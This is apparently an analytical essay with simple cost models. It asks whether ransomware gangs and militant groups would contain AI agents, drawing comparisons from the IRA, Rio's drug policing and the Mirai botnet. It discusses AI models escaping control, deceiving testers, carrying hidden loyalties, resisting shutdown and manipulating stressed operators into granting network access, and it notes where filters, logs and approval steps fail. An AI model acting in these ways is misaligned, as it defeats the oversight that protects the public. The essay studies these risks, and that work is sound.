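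A gang that spares hospitals or Russian computers is choosing whom to harm, not containing a tool that might have aims of its own. When conventional ransomware checks a computer's language and stops, it is following an instruction its programmer wrote. The check may contain a bug, but the program will never try to get around it.

A gang can tell an AI agent to leave hospitals alone, but this only works if the agent understands the instruction and follows it. Containment has to work even when the agent misunderstands or ignores the instruction. For example, the gang could give the agent access to only one victim's systems at a time, or have a person approve each attack before it starts. A gang that gave a capable agent free use of the internet and relied on written instructions could have very strict rules about targets and almost no containment.

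DarkSide's and LockBit's human partners are a closer comparison because they have aims of their own. Both gangs learned that a partner can break the rules for a share of one ransom. They could respond by vetting new partners and expelling bad ones. LockBit could also undo some of the harm with a tool that unlocked the hospital's files.

None of this would work well on a powerful AI. Vetting is less useful if the AI can behave well whenever it is tested. Expulsion works on a partner who needs the gang's software and brand, and an escaped AI may need neither. By definition, the operators of an escaped AI can't correct what it does next, so an apology and a free key after twelve days would come too late. Even the JADEPUFFER operator, whose agent never escaped, could not have given the first victim a free key as LockBit did, because the key no longer existed.

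Still, habits of restraint may help a little. A gang that already separates its members' access to money, victims and software has some of what it needs to limit an agent. A gang that depends on tolerant police at home has another reason to be careful, since it could lose that protection if an agent entered a local hospital's network without being told to.

### AI models that report their users

An AI might also inform on the gang, a danger that no earlier criminal software posed. In tests, some models have tried to alert the authorities to wrongdoing rather than just refusing to help with it.

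Anthropic described this behaviour in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a computer's command line, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test it found evidence that a drug company had falsified clinical trial results, and tried to email the American drug regulator. Earlier Claude models did similar things, but less readily.

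The software developer Theo Browne turned this scenario into a public test called SnitchBench, which counts how often models contact the authorities or the press. When the programmer Simon Willison reran parts of it in *How often do LLMs snitch?* (2025), the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote to journalists as well. Criminals could therefore be reported by their own AI even if they avoided the big American companies' models.

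Whether a model reports misconduct depends heavily on circumstances. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged a range of realistic cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between families of models. Rates rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when its task was more complicated or when it had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an automated tool for testing models, found that some models reported "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

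A gang would be unlikely to tell its agent to act boldly for the public good, and it would usually keep the agent busy with complicated work. It could also retrain an open-weight model on examples of AI obeying criminal instructions, which may well make the model less likely to report the gang. On the other hand, the gang's crimes would be much more blatant than falsified paperwork. All of these tests used invented companies, and no public case shows a model reporting a real gang. The nearest real event is the false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to a police department during a test, but that tip was not about the model's user.

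A gang might restrict its agent's connections even if the agent is unlikely to inform on it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent will try to report the gang at some point, and a 10% chance that the report would lead to arrests that the members would pay $40 million to avoid. The expected loss is $80,000. A $20,000 filter on outgoing messages that stops 90% of reports would reduce that loss by $72,000, so the gang should buy it.

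After that, only $8,000 of expected loss remains, so fear of informers no longer justifies expensive measures, such as hiring a specialist to look for signs of deception or a person to approve every important action. But an AI trying to escape may be much harder to stop than one trying to send an email, because it could wait for a better opportunity or behave well until its operators trust it with more. A filter designed to catch messages to the police would do little against these strategies, although it would block some escape routes.

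Cutting off the AI's network access altogether would do more to stop it from informing on the gang, and it would be real containment. A gang that uses AI to plan burglaries or sort stolen documents might accept that. A ransomware gang couldn't, because its agent has to work on other people's computers, many of which have their own internet connections and email. It would have to give up using the agent this way or accept some chance that the agent would report it.

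A filter doesn't protect a gang whose model runs on an AI company's servers, because the company can watch for misuse itself and call the police whether or not the model objects. A gang that fears exposure therefore has good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines. This protects its secrets, but it also removes the company, the only outsider that might have noticed an agent getting out of control and switched it off.

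## Would groups with political aims contain their AI?

A group that wants to change or rule a society usually needs that society to survive. Insurgents who hope to govern a country will one day want its taxpayers, hospitals and power stations. Until then they depend on people who hide, fund and join them, and those people may stop helping if the group harms them or their neighbours. An escaped AI could wreck the society the group wants to change or rule and drive away its supporters, so a political group seems to have at least as much reason as a ransomware gang to contain its AI.

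Militant groups have lost support through excessive violence before. Al-Qaida's Saudi branch at first killed Muslim civilians as well as Westerners, which helped the government portray the jihadists as murderers, according to an analysis published by the American radio station WEKU (2011). In *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro writes that people in the Iraqi province of Anbar turned against al-Qaida in Iraq in 2006, partly because it attacked civilians who disagreed with it. A captured letter in his earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008), shows that the group's leaders had seen this danger and told a cell in Ramadi to choose its victims more carefully, or "people will start fighting us in the streets".

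Suppose a political group has the same $20 million at stake as the gang in the spending model, and would lose another $30 million in donations and recruits if its supporters blamed it for an escape. The group would spend $3.2 million on containment and accept a 2% risk of escape instead of 5%. But supporters can only blame the group if they know it was responsible. If it thinks there is a one in five chance they would find out, its expected loss from an escape is only $26 million, and it accepts a 3.8% risk. A group might easily disown an AI that did its damage over the internet, whereas villagers usually know who planted a bomb in their market.

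Some political groups don't depend on the society they attack. A movement fighting a foreign army may be glad to see the foreigners' banks fail, and one based in villages with little electricity may expect an escaped AI to hurt its enemies far more than its friends. But the group would be relying on the AI to stay among those enemies, and an escaped AI has no particular reason to do that.

### The terrorist's dilemma

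Leaders who want limited violence may not get it, because other people carry out the attacks. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Shapiro argues that leaders can control those people only by giving up some secrecy.

Subordinates often want more violence than their leaders do. People who are good at violence tend to enjoy it. Members in hiding also hear less about how the public reacted to an attack, and members of an isolated cell can come to value action for its own sake. So leaders demand reports and receipts. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, recalled spending more time on accounts than on training or preparing attacks. Al-Qaida in Iraq kept spreadsheets of the salaries it paid to hundreds of fighters, and even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that sought mass death, produced paperwork.

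A group's enemies can obtain any of these records, as well as its messages. In 2013 American intelligence reportedly intercepted a message from al-Qaida's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, to his deputy in Yemen, and drone strikes followed. Shapiro thinks Zawahiri had few other options, though critics called him a poor manager.

The 2008 paper turns the leader's choice into a formal model. In a simplified version, a leader knows which attack would help the cause most and the operative doesn't. The leader can send instructions, but the police may intercept them, so the chance that the attack succeeds falls from l to h. Without instructions, the operative would choose an attack that does political damage D to the group's own cause if it succeeds. A failed attack costs the group f. Staying silent therefore costs the leader l · D + (1 − l) · f on average, while instructing an obedient operative costs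 (1 − h) · f. The leader should send instructions only when

D > f · (l − h) / l

If l is 80% and h is 60%, the leader should stay silent unless the operative's own choice would do more than a quarter as much damage as a failed attack. A leader who cares about the group's reputation may therefore have good reason to tolerate some misdirected violence.

Operatives with aims of their own are harder still to manage, because they may ignore instructions and they are armed. Shapiro interviewed David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. Ervine pointed out that an admiral doesn't have to worry about a sailor coming off watch and shooting him, as Ervine's own commander did.

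Shapiro's evidence includes captured documents and 108 memoirs from members of 40 groups. The documents probably make such groups seem to do more paperwork than they do, since an army can only capture records from groups that keep them. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, is also an awkward case for his argument. According to Marone's (2014) review of the book, the IRA reorganised into small cells between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new organisational technology, which he thinks is rare among terrorists, though Marone asks whether it is. AI could be another example of such technology.

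### An AI as the subordinate

A leader who gives work to an AI agent has the same basic problem as one who gives it to a cell. Both act out of the leader's sight and may have different aims. Leaders know roughly how human recruits will deviate, usually by using too much violence, but an AI's unwanted goals could be unrelated to the group's cause.

Giving instructions is much less risky if the AI runs on the group's own machine, because a leader can type in pages of political guidance without using a courier or a phone. In the formula, h rises almost to l, so the leader should correct even small mistakes. The advantage disappears if the AI runs on a company's servers, because the leader then sends every instruction to an outsider. It shrinks if the AI works on other people's networks and has to report back.

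Records are still dangerous to the group because an agent's log can contain every order it received and every step it took, which would help a prosecutor more than receipts would. But the group needs that log to find out whether the agent is deceiving it. Anthropic took months to find one of its security incidents even with transcripts, and a group that regularly wiped its logs could never have found it.

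Police often turn prisoners into informers by offering them shorter sentences. They can't win over an AI that way, or with money for its family, but somebody could tamper with its loyalty before the group downloads it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the term "secret loyalties" for models that someone has trained to work covertly for an outside party. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models aren't capable enough to scheme in this way but may be soon, and that such scheming would be hard to detect. They are concerned about American government systems, and include terrorist groups among the possible attackers. But a militant group running a stranger's model would face the same risk and be far less able to check for it.

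A group can copy an AI, which it can't do with a trusted lieutenant. It can test one copy in a hundred invented situations before giving another any real work. It can also delete a misbehaving copy without provoking a mutiny, a freedom Ervine's leaders lacked. But all the copies share the same flaws, so a hundred of them could go wrong together, whereas a rogue cell might carry out one disastrous attack. If the copies resisted shutdown, the leaders would be in the same position as Ervine's admiral.

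Leaders can explain their aims to an AI more easily than to a human recruit, but they have more trouble telling whether it shares those aims. Leaders who are tired of unruly recruits may notice the advantage before the problem and give the AI more freedom than they should.

### What militant groups do with AI now

Militant groups are a long way from giving an AI this much responsibility. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that their use of AI was still experimental and that organised criminals had adopted it faster. For example, the Islamic State's Afghan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, but this never became an established method. Only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025 featured AI-generated content. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) describes militants trying out AI without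 being sure what to do with it.

According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), followers of extremist groups regularly ask how AI can help with attacks. Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, finds that both movements' affiliates and supporters use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. The documented uses mostly involve chatbots and tools for making images, video and translations, which have little ability to escape anyone's control.

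When these groups warn their followers about AI, the warnings are mostly about surveillance. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide from a pro-Islamic State technology outlet that expressed deep concern about AI companies collecting data. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the label, reportedly after other jihadists had mocked it. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, consider the magazine's technical advice naive, but note that it showed some awareness of privacy and seemed to favour a chatbot whose maker promises not to collect personal data. Small Wars Journal reports that the magazine also told readers not to share sensitive information that could expose them. Harmouch found that al-Qaida-linked militants also warned about deepfakes, which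 they said could infiltrate or manipulate their online discussions.

Loss of control hardly comes up. The magazine came closest when it warned readers against using AI carelessly or relying on it too much. In 2025, a pro-al-Qaida foundation published translations of Western writing on AI and war, some of which discuss whether machines can replace human judgement. Harmouch reads the series as mainly about whether superior technology decides wars.

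This is weak evidence about how the groups would treat a more powerful AI, because they were writing for supporters whose chatbots couldn't escape. It does suggest that they would notice the danger of surveillance first. Fear of surveillance might lead a group to keep its AI on a disconnected machine, which would also help contain it, or to delete the AI's logs, which would make the AI harder to supervise.

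### The Provisional IRA and its own bombs

A militant group can learn to handle a dangerous tool carefully after it has killed enough of the group's members. The Provisional IRA started with unstable bombs and inexperienced people. *Micro-Patterns of Violence*, Kowalski's study of the IRA's first ten years, cites a count of 105 paramilitaries killed by their own devices between 1969 and 1980. Ninety were republicans, who wanted a united Ireland, though not all belonged to the Provisional IRA.

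The IRA responded partly by changing its designs. A safety feature that made bombs less likely to explode too early appeared by late 1970 and reportedly became standard during 1971. But the number of people the IRA killed by accident, counting both its own members and civilians, peaked in 1972. In May of that year, one premature explosion in Belfast killed four members and four civilians. The yearly total generally fell afterwards, but so did the number of explosions in Northern Ireland, so the decline wasn't due to the safety feature alone. The Independent's *IRA 'OWN GOALS'* puts the IRA's losses over the whole conflict at around 120, including accidental shootings. If the two counts are roughly comparable, most of these deaths happened in the first decade.

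Poor training probably explains some of the early deaths. Seán Mac Stiofáin, a former IRA chief of staff, wrote that Derry had a waiting list for recruits, but Joe Cahill, one of the founders, remembered that many volunteers in 1969 and 1970 got their first weapons training when they went out to fire them. Kowalski thinks Cahill's account is closer to the truth. The IRA adopted a safety feature that left its bombs as deadly as before, but it skimped on training, which would have slowed it down just as it was growing fastest. Most ways of containing an AI are more like the training, because they take time or make the AI less useful.

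The IRA also got much clearer warnings than a group would get from an AI that rarely fails. Nobody could overlook a premature explosion, and one dying bomb maker told his comrades what he had done wrong.

Learning from accidents could itself be dangerous. In November 1973, during a fight with soldiers in Belfast, a stray bullet from an IRA gunman killed a civilian, John Lundy. The IRA investigated and wrote a report, which turned up in the attic of a local bar in 1976 and helped to convict one of the gunmen. The case illustrates Shapiro's argument well. John Crawley, another former member, claims that such reviews were rare.

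The IRA had political reasons to avoid killing civilians by accident, and *Killing Range*, a study of its brigades, found that technical expertise significantly reduced civilian casualties. But the IRA also took risks to keep up with its rivals, as Kowalski notes, and it tolerated a great deal of failure. According to *The Role of Sectarianism in the Provisional IRA Campaign, 1969-1997*, it killed 1,740 people, 641 of them civilians, and was either unable or unwilling to recognise the gap between its intentions and the results. Yet it kept enough support to fight for almost three decades. Supporters' disapproval restrained the IRA, but only enough to keep the campaign going.

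### When a group is losing

A political group has less to protect when it is losing. Suppose the group with $20 million at stake is 90% sure that the army will destroy it within a year, whatever its AI does. It then has only a 10% chance of keeping what an escape would put at risk, so its stake falls to $2 million. This is the cut-off in the spending model, so the group spends nothing on containment.

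A group that is losing a war may also gain from removing restrictions already on its AI. If a contained AI gives the group a 2% chance of turning the war around and an uncontained one gives it 10%, members who otherwise expect to die may choose the uncontained one even if it is likely to escape.

A group that is being defeated may also lose the people who know how to contain its AI. Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dying.

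Still, some groups stop fighting before they reach this point. The Ulster Volunteer Force declared a ceasefire in 1994, and Ervine claimed that its leaders would have stopped much earlier if they hadn't feared their own rank and file. A group that can surrender on decent terms has a future that it would lose if its AI escaped. An amnesty might therefore make a losing group more careful with its AI.

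### Escape as a threat

A group might even want its enemies to fear that its AI will escape. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a "threat that leaves something to chance". A country can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it too, because carrying out the threat would be mad. But it can send troops into a disputed city and create a small risk that accident or panic will start the war. The enemy has to take this risk seriously because the war could start without either side deliberately choosing it.

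Suppose the group with $26 million at stake wants a concession worth $20 million to it that would cost the government $50 million. An escape would do $10 billion of damage to everyone else. If the group threatens to release its AI deliberately, the government can refuse the concession, because the group would lose $26 million and gain nothing by then carrying out the threat.

So the group loosens the AI's restrictions and promises to tighten them once the government gives in. If refusing carries a 1% risk that the AI escapes, a government that counts the public's losses as its own expects to lose $100 million, twice the cost of conceding. The group would bear so little of the damage that it expects to lose only $260,000, so the threat is worth making if the government is more than 1.3% likely to give in.

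However, the threat only makes sense if the group can contain its AI. If the AI escaped early, the group would have nothing to bargain with. The government would also make the concession to lower the risk of an escape, so it should refuse if the AI would be just as likely to escape afterward. With these numbers, the concession would be worthwhile only if tightening the restrictions cut the risk from 1% to below 0.5%.

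The group also has to keep the risk near 1% during the standoff, and an AI makes this harder than it was in Schelling's examples. The risk in those examples came from accidents, but an AI that is trying to escape might exploit the first restriction the group loosens. It might also escape unnoticed, and a government that suspects it already has would have little reason to give in.

The government would also have little reason to trust the group not to repeat the threat the following month. It would want proof that the AI exists and is dangerous, and supplying that proof could help the police find it. The group would be openly endangering the people it claims to fight for.

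Bluffing would be safer. The group could claim that it barely controlled a dangerous AI when it actually had the AI under tight control, or had no such AI at all. But governments would expect bluffs and ignore most of them, so a group that wanted to be believed might have to run a real risk of losing control.

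## Does police pressure make a group more careful or less?

The threat of arrest can make a gang more or less careful with its AI, depending on what attracts the police. A gang that fears attention has a reason to keep its AI hidden and offline, which also makes an escape less likely. But containment takes time and requires equipment and staff, which suppliers, neighbours or former employees might notice. A gang that expects to be in prison within months also has less reason to prevent problems that would come later.

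### Adding arrest to the spending model

The gang in the spending model has $20 million at stake, spends $2.3 million on containment and accepts a 5% risk of escape. If containment is conspicuous, its true price is higher than the amount the gang pays out. A specialist may talk, extra machines have to come from somewhere, and an AI's logs are evidence, much as receipts were for Shapiro's militants. Let a be the expected cost of arrest that each dollar of containment adds. The gang then minimises

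(1 + a) · c + p₀ · exp(−kc) · S

and leaves a residual risk of (1 + a)/(kS). If each $1 million of containment adds $1 million in expected cost of arrest, a is 1. Spending falls to $1.6 million and the residual risk doubles to 10%.

Other precautions help to hide the gang. An AI on a disconnected machine sends nothing that anyone could trace. If each dollar spent this way lowers the gang's expected cost of arrest by 50 cents, a is −0.5, so the gang spends $3 million and accepts a 2.5% risk. Fear of the police should therefore push groups towards disconnecting their AI and away from keeping logs or hiring specialists. A ransomware gang needs its agent online, so police pressure would mostly discourage it from taking precautions.

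The police can also raise the stake, S, by punishing escapes specifically. If S rises from 20 to 40, the gang spends $3 million on containment and the risk of escape falls to 2.5%. If containment is also conspicuous (a = 1), the two effects cancel out, and the gang again spends $2.3 million and faces a 5% risk.

The stake depends on how much an escape changes the chance of arrest, which need not be high to begin with. Let q be the chance that the police catch the whole gang if its AI never escapes, and r the chance if it does. The gang has $20 million, which it would lose through either an escape or an arrest, and its members would together pay $40 million to stay out of prison. In millions of dollars, the stake is

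S = 20 · (1 − q) + 40 · (r − q)

If the police ignore the gang until its AI escapes, and then have an even chance of catching everyone, q is 0, r is 0.5, and the stake is $40 million, as above. If the gang instead faces an even chance of arrest whatever its AI does, an escape doesn't make prison more likely, and the gang already has only an even chance of keeping its money. The stake falls to $10 million, so the gang spends $1.6 million and accepts a 10% risk, twice what it would accept with no police.

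Police pressure may also make containment worse even if a gang spends the same amount on it. A gang that keeps losing servers has to keep rebuilding the restrictions on its AI, often in a hurry. Rebuilding every few weeks gives it many more chances to make a configuration mistake, which is how Anthropic's security incidents began.

On the other hand, police pressure may deter some gangs from running an AI at all. In the original example, containment and expected losses cost the gang $3.3 million. If containment is conspicuous, the total rises to $5.2 million, including the added risk of arrest, so a gang that expected to gain $4 million from its AI would give it up. But each gang that carries on accepts twice the risk of an escape, so the expected number of escapes falls only if more than half of the gangs stop.

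### When drug traffickers fight the police

Governments have run into a similar problem with drug cartels. In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, examines why some crackdowns lead traffickers to attack police and soldiers while others lead them to stop fighting. He argues that traffickers hold back when the state comes down harder on those who fight, and fight back when it treats all traffickers alike. He calls this difference in treatment the "conditionality" of repression.

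An earlier paper, Lessing's *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (2014), sets out the reasoning in a formal model. Traffickers bribe police officers to leave them alone. A crackdown lets officers demand larger bribes because they have more to overlook, and a trafficker can lower the bribe by threatening them. In one numerical example, arming under light enforcement would cut the trafficker's loss rate from 24% to 18%, which isn't worth the cost of the guns. After a crackdown, arming would cut the rate from 44% to 28%, so the trafficker arms and ends up fighting 30% of the time.

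This happens only where corruption is so common that officers fear the traffickers more than they fear punishment for taking bribes. Enough conditionality prevents it, however harsh the state is overall. Extreme force would prevent it even without conditionality, but Lessing points out that a state may be unable to afford such force or unwilling to use it.

His clearest evidence comes from Rio de Janeiro. For decades the police there raided the favelas, poor neighbourhoods where armed gangs sold drugs, and shot suspects whether or not they resisted, so traffickers had little to gain by not shooting back. In a survey of 230 traffickers, 68% had been in a gunfight with the police, but only 53% had ever been arrested.

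In 2001, in a handful of favelas, the police stopped actively pursuing traffickers who kept their weapons out of sight, sold no drugs near schools and employed no children. Homicides there fell to zero in the first year. A new commander brought back the old methods in 2003, and the traffickers in those favelas returned to confrontation. This is useful evidence because the policy changed twice in the same neighbourhoods.

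Rio applied the idea more widely from 2008, under the name Pacification. The government announced in advance which favelas it would occupy, so traffickers could leave or disarm. The police then put reducing violence ahead of making arrests. In 2010 about 2,700 police and soldiers entered Alemão, the stronghold of the city's largest gang. Officials had expected a bloody battle with 500 to 1,000 or more armed men, but the operation took a few hours and three people died. By 2012 violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68%. Dealers kept selling drugs, but mostly without displaying guns.

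Mexican President Felipe Calderón sent the army after the cartels when he took office in 2006 and promised to pursue them all equally. Violence between the cartels and the state rose ninefold. Towards the end of his term, the government concentrated on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel, while denying it. In 2012 a captured Zeta leader said he had told his men in one state to lie low and avoid clashes with federal forces.

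The book's other case is Colombia, where Pablo Escobar used bombings and assassinations to fight extradition to the United States. President César Gaviria offered leniency to traffickers who turned themselves in and gave up violence. This restrained Escobar until he escaped from prison, according to a summary of Lessing's account by InSight Crime, a news site that covers organised crime in Latin America.

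Lessing acknowledges that he has few cases and poor data, and that some of the most important factors, such as how common corruption is, are hard to observe. Rio also staffed the new units with fresh recruits who had different training. He doubts that this explains the result, because traffickers stopped fighting while elite police and soldiers still occupied many of the favelas. InSight Crime reports that violence returned after the city spread the programme over too many favelas.

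Drug traffickers choose whether to shoot, but a gang running an AI can choose only how much to spend on preventing an escape. In both cases, the incentive to behave well comes from faring better than groups that don't, so a crackdown that leaves both kinds of group equally badly off removes it.

### ALPHV drops its ban on hospitals

The ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, rented its software to partners under rules that banned attacks on hospitals. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted its operations. According to HIPAA Journal, within hours of the official announcement the gang claimed to have recovered its websites and told its partners, "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere."

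In February 2024, CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the health department updated their joint warning, *#StopRansomware* (2023), to report that ALPHV had leaked data from nearly 70 victims since mid-December. Health care was the most common sector among the victims, which the agencies thought was "likely" a response to the gang's call for attacks on hospitals.

The agencies gave no comparable figure for the months before the operation, so the size of the increase is unknown. The ban may have had little effect even before the operation. ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* notes that ransomware gangs had broken earlier promises to spare health care, although it describes ALPHV's concentration on the sector as fairly new.

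ALPHV kept only its ban on attacking targets in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Lessing's argument would explain why, since police in that region could have stopped tolerating the gang if it broke this rule. The FBI, by contrast, had already attacked the gang while its hospital ban was in force, and the gang may have concluded that it gained nothing by sparing hospitals.

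ALPHV may simply have wanted revenge, or it may have offered more targets to keep partners who were thinking of leaving. Pressure doesn't always make a gang less careful, as DarkSide's promise of restraint after the Colonial Pipeline attack suggests. ALPHV's reaction is still a bad sign for containment, because a gang can restore a rule about hospitals after abandoning it, but may not be able to restore an AI's restrictions after removing them in anger.

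### The release of Mirai

Three young Americans built Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders. It combined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that its operators could use to knock a website offline. They used the botnet to attack competitors and demand money from companies, and they rented it to other criminals. At the end of September 2016, one of them, Paras Jha, posted the program's code on a forum where anyone could copy it.

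According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha posted the code online so that, if the police found it on his or his partners' computers, he could claim it might have come from anyone. He also securely erased the virtual machine on which he had run Mirai. The agreement dates these acts to 2017, evidently by mistake, since the conspiracy charged in the Justice Department's *Information* (2017) ended on October 4, 2016.

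It isn't clear how close investigators were when Jha posted the Mirai code, but he evidently thought a search was possible. The Justice Department's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* says only that the three became subjects of a federal investigation over the botnet they created that summer and autumn. Mirai had knocked a well-known security journalist's site offline shortly before the post, and the journalist publicly named Jha in January 2017 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

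Other criminals quickly took up the code. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked infections over seven months. The original botnet had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. After the release, competing operators developed dozens of variants, and the total reached about 600,000. One variant caused an outage at the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom in November. An attack in October disrupted Twitter, Spotify and other large services, and ITPro's *Mirai* reports that the FBI does not believe Mirai's three creators were responsible.

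Jha's decision has the same structure as the spending model, although no AI was involved and Mirai had no aims of its own. Publishing the code made his conviction slightly less likely and left strangers to bear the damage. He lost little by it, because he and his partners had built a different botnet of more than 100,000 devices by the following February. A gang that can download and retrain another open-weight model would likewise have little reason to keep its current AI out of other people's hands.

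Police pressure could also frighten a gang into deleting its only copy of an AI, and then nobody would have to contain it. Jha's fear of the police led him to destroy one copy of his code and distribute another, and a gang with an AI might do either. It would probably delete the AI if that were enough to remove the evidence. If it still hoped to use the AI after a raid, it would have a reason to leave copies where the police couldn't seize them, though the gang might not be able to supervise them there.

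### A cornered operator is easier to persuade

In many forms of containment, the last barrier is a person who can refuse the AI's requests. The AI might try to persuade that person to give it more freedom, and police pressure may unintentionally make its arguments more convincing.

Suppose the gang's AI offers to help it avoid arrest in return for unrestricted internet access. The gang is sure that the AI would then escape, costing the gang its $20 million. When police pressure is low, the police have a 10% chance of catching the gang, and the AI promises to halve it. Arrest would cost the gang the $20 million and its freedom, which it values at $40 million, so refusing has an expected cost of $6 million. The gang should refuse, because accepting has an expected cost of $22 million even if the AI keeps its promise. The gang would lose the $20 million for certain and still face a 5% chance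 of prison.

Now suppose the chance of arrest is 80%, and the AI again promises to halve it. Refusing costs the gang $48 million on average. Accepting costs $36 million if the AI keeps its promise and $52 million if it does nothing to help. The gang should therefore accept if it thinks the AI is more than 25% likely to keep its promise. The AI is the same as before, but the gang now has much less to lose.

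Real people in this position would also have trouble judging the offer. They might have an hour to decide instead of a month. They couldn't consult an outside expert, and if they suspected an informer, they might not want to consult each other. The AI could start to look like the only adviser with no reason to betray them. If the gang also relied on it to watch for police, it could exaggerate the danger, and they would have no independent way to check.

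No AI is known to have persuaded a criminal to release it, so we can only guess how often this would work. Some people become more suspicious under pressure and would switch everything off. But desperate groups sometimes take extreme steps, as Aum Shinrikyo did in 1995 when it expected police raids, and an AI would need to persuade only one member with access.

A gang could protect itself by setting rules for its AI in advance. It might require two members to approve any new access, or arrange for the AI to shut down if nobody checked in. These measures are easy to set up, but they are hardest to keep up when members are in hiding or under arrest. The gang would also have to plan for its own defeat, which optimistic criminals may be reluctant to do.

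### Can police tell which groups contain their AI?

Lessing's remedy depends on whether police can see who is behaving well. He told InSight Crime that a government needs a "bright line" between what it will tolerate and what it won't. Police can see whether a trafficker is carrying a rifle, but they usually can't see whether an AI on a hidden server has restrictions. An AI waiting for a chance to escape may also look just like a well-contained one.

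Ordinary policing might unintentionally favour careful groups to some extent. An AI that operates across the internet leaves more traces than one on a disconnected machine, so the police are more likely to find it. But the police notice activity, so a closely supervised agent that extorts a hundred companies would attract far more attention than an unsupervised one that had done nothing yet.

Police pressure does much less to make a gang careful if the police also catch gangs whose AI hasn't escaped. Suppose the police have a 50% chance of catching a gang whose AI escapes (r = 0.5) and a 25% chance of catching one whose AI doesn't (q = 0.25). The stake, S, is then $25 million, and the gang accepts a 4% risk, only slightly below the 5% it would accept with no police. If the chance of catching a gang whose AI doesn't escape rises above one in three, the gang takes less care than it would with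 no police.

The police could wait for an escape and then punish whoever was responsible, but they would have to notice the escape and trace it. If they could trace only one escape in five, the gang's chance of arrest after an escape would fall from 50% to 10%. It would then have $24 million at stake instead of $40 million, and would accept a risk of 4.2% instead of 2.5%. The threat of punishment also would not deter the worst escapes, because nobody would be left to carry it out.

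Punishing a group when its AI escapes also gives it a reason to hide the escape, just when an early warning might be most valuable. Governments could offer shorter sentences to criminals who report that they have lost control. The Mirai botnet case is a partial precedent. The Justice Department credits Mirai's creators with extensive help to the FBI, and a judge sentenced them to five years' probation, community service and $127,000 in restitution, but no prison time.

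However, leniency reduces the gang's losses from an escape. If reporting an escape would cut the expected cost of prison from $20 million to $10 million, the gang stands to lose $30 million from an escape instead of $40 million, and the risk it accepts rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. Leniency is worthwhile only if early warnings reduce the average damage from an escape by more than a quarter. That seems plausible if someone can still shut the AI down, but unlikely otherwise.

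Another possibility is to judge containment after an arrest, when the police have the gang's machines and can examine how it restricted its AI. A court could then add years to the sentences of those who took no precautions. If avoiding the extra years is worth $10 million to the members and the gang has an even chance of arrest, basic precautions are worth another $5 million to it. This doesn't require anyone to inspect a hidden server. But it would reward the precautions that investigators know how to check, so a gang might buy restrictions that look good in court and do little to hold a capable AI. The best proof of careful supervision would be a complete set of logs, which would also prove the gang's other crimes.

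Any such policy would be hard to defend in public. Rio's security chief had to explain why officers were ignoring open drug sales in an occupied favela, and answered that at least nobody in the footage seemed to be armed. A minister who went easier on a fraud ring because it had kept its AI under control would find it even harder to point to a benefit, since the benefit would be that the AI didn't escape. Harsh policing is also often popular. The Journal of Democracy reports that after a later massacre in a police raid on Rio's favelas, most Brazilians supported the operation.

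Even a government willing to take the criticism would need its agencies to act together. In Mexico, the army, the navy and the federal police competed to capture famous traffickers, which made it hard to reward any cartel for restraint. An online gang may face the police of dozens of countries. If one country's police promise to go easy on gangs that contain their AI and another's raid every gang they can find, a gang has little reason to rely on the promise.

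## Do rivals and the wish for more autonomy weaken containment over time?

A group that contains its AI well at first may not keep doing so. Containment slows an AI down, so a gang may lose business to faster rivals. After months without an incident, paying someone to approve the AI's actions can start to look like a waste of money. Rivals sometimes strengthen containment instead, because a group that fears theft has a reason to lock its AI away.

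### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

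A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

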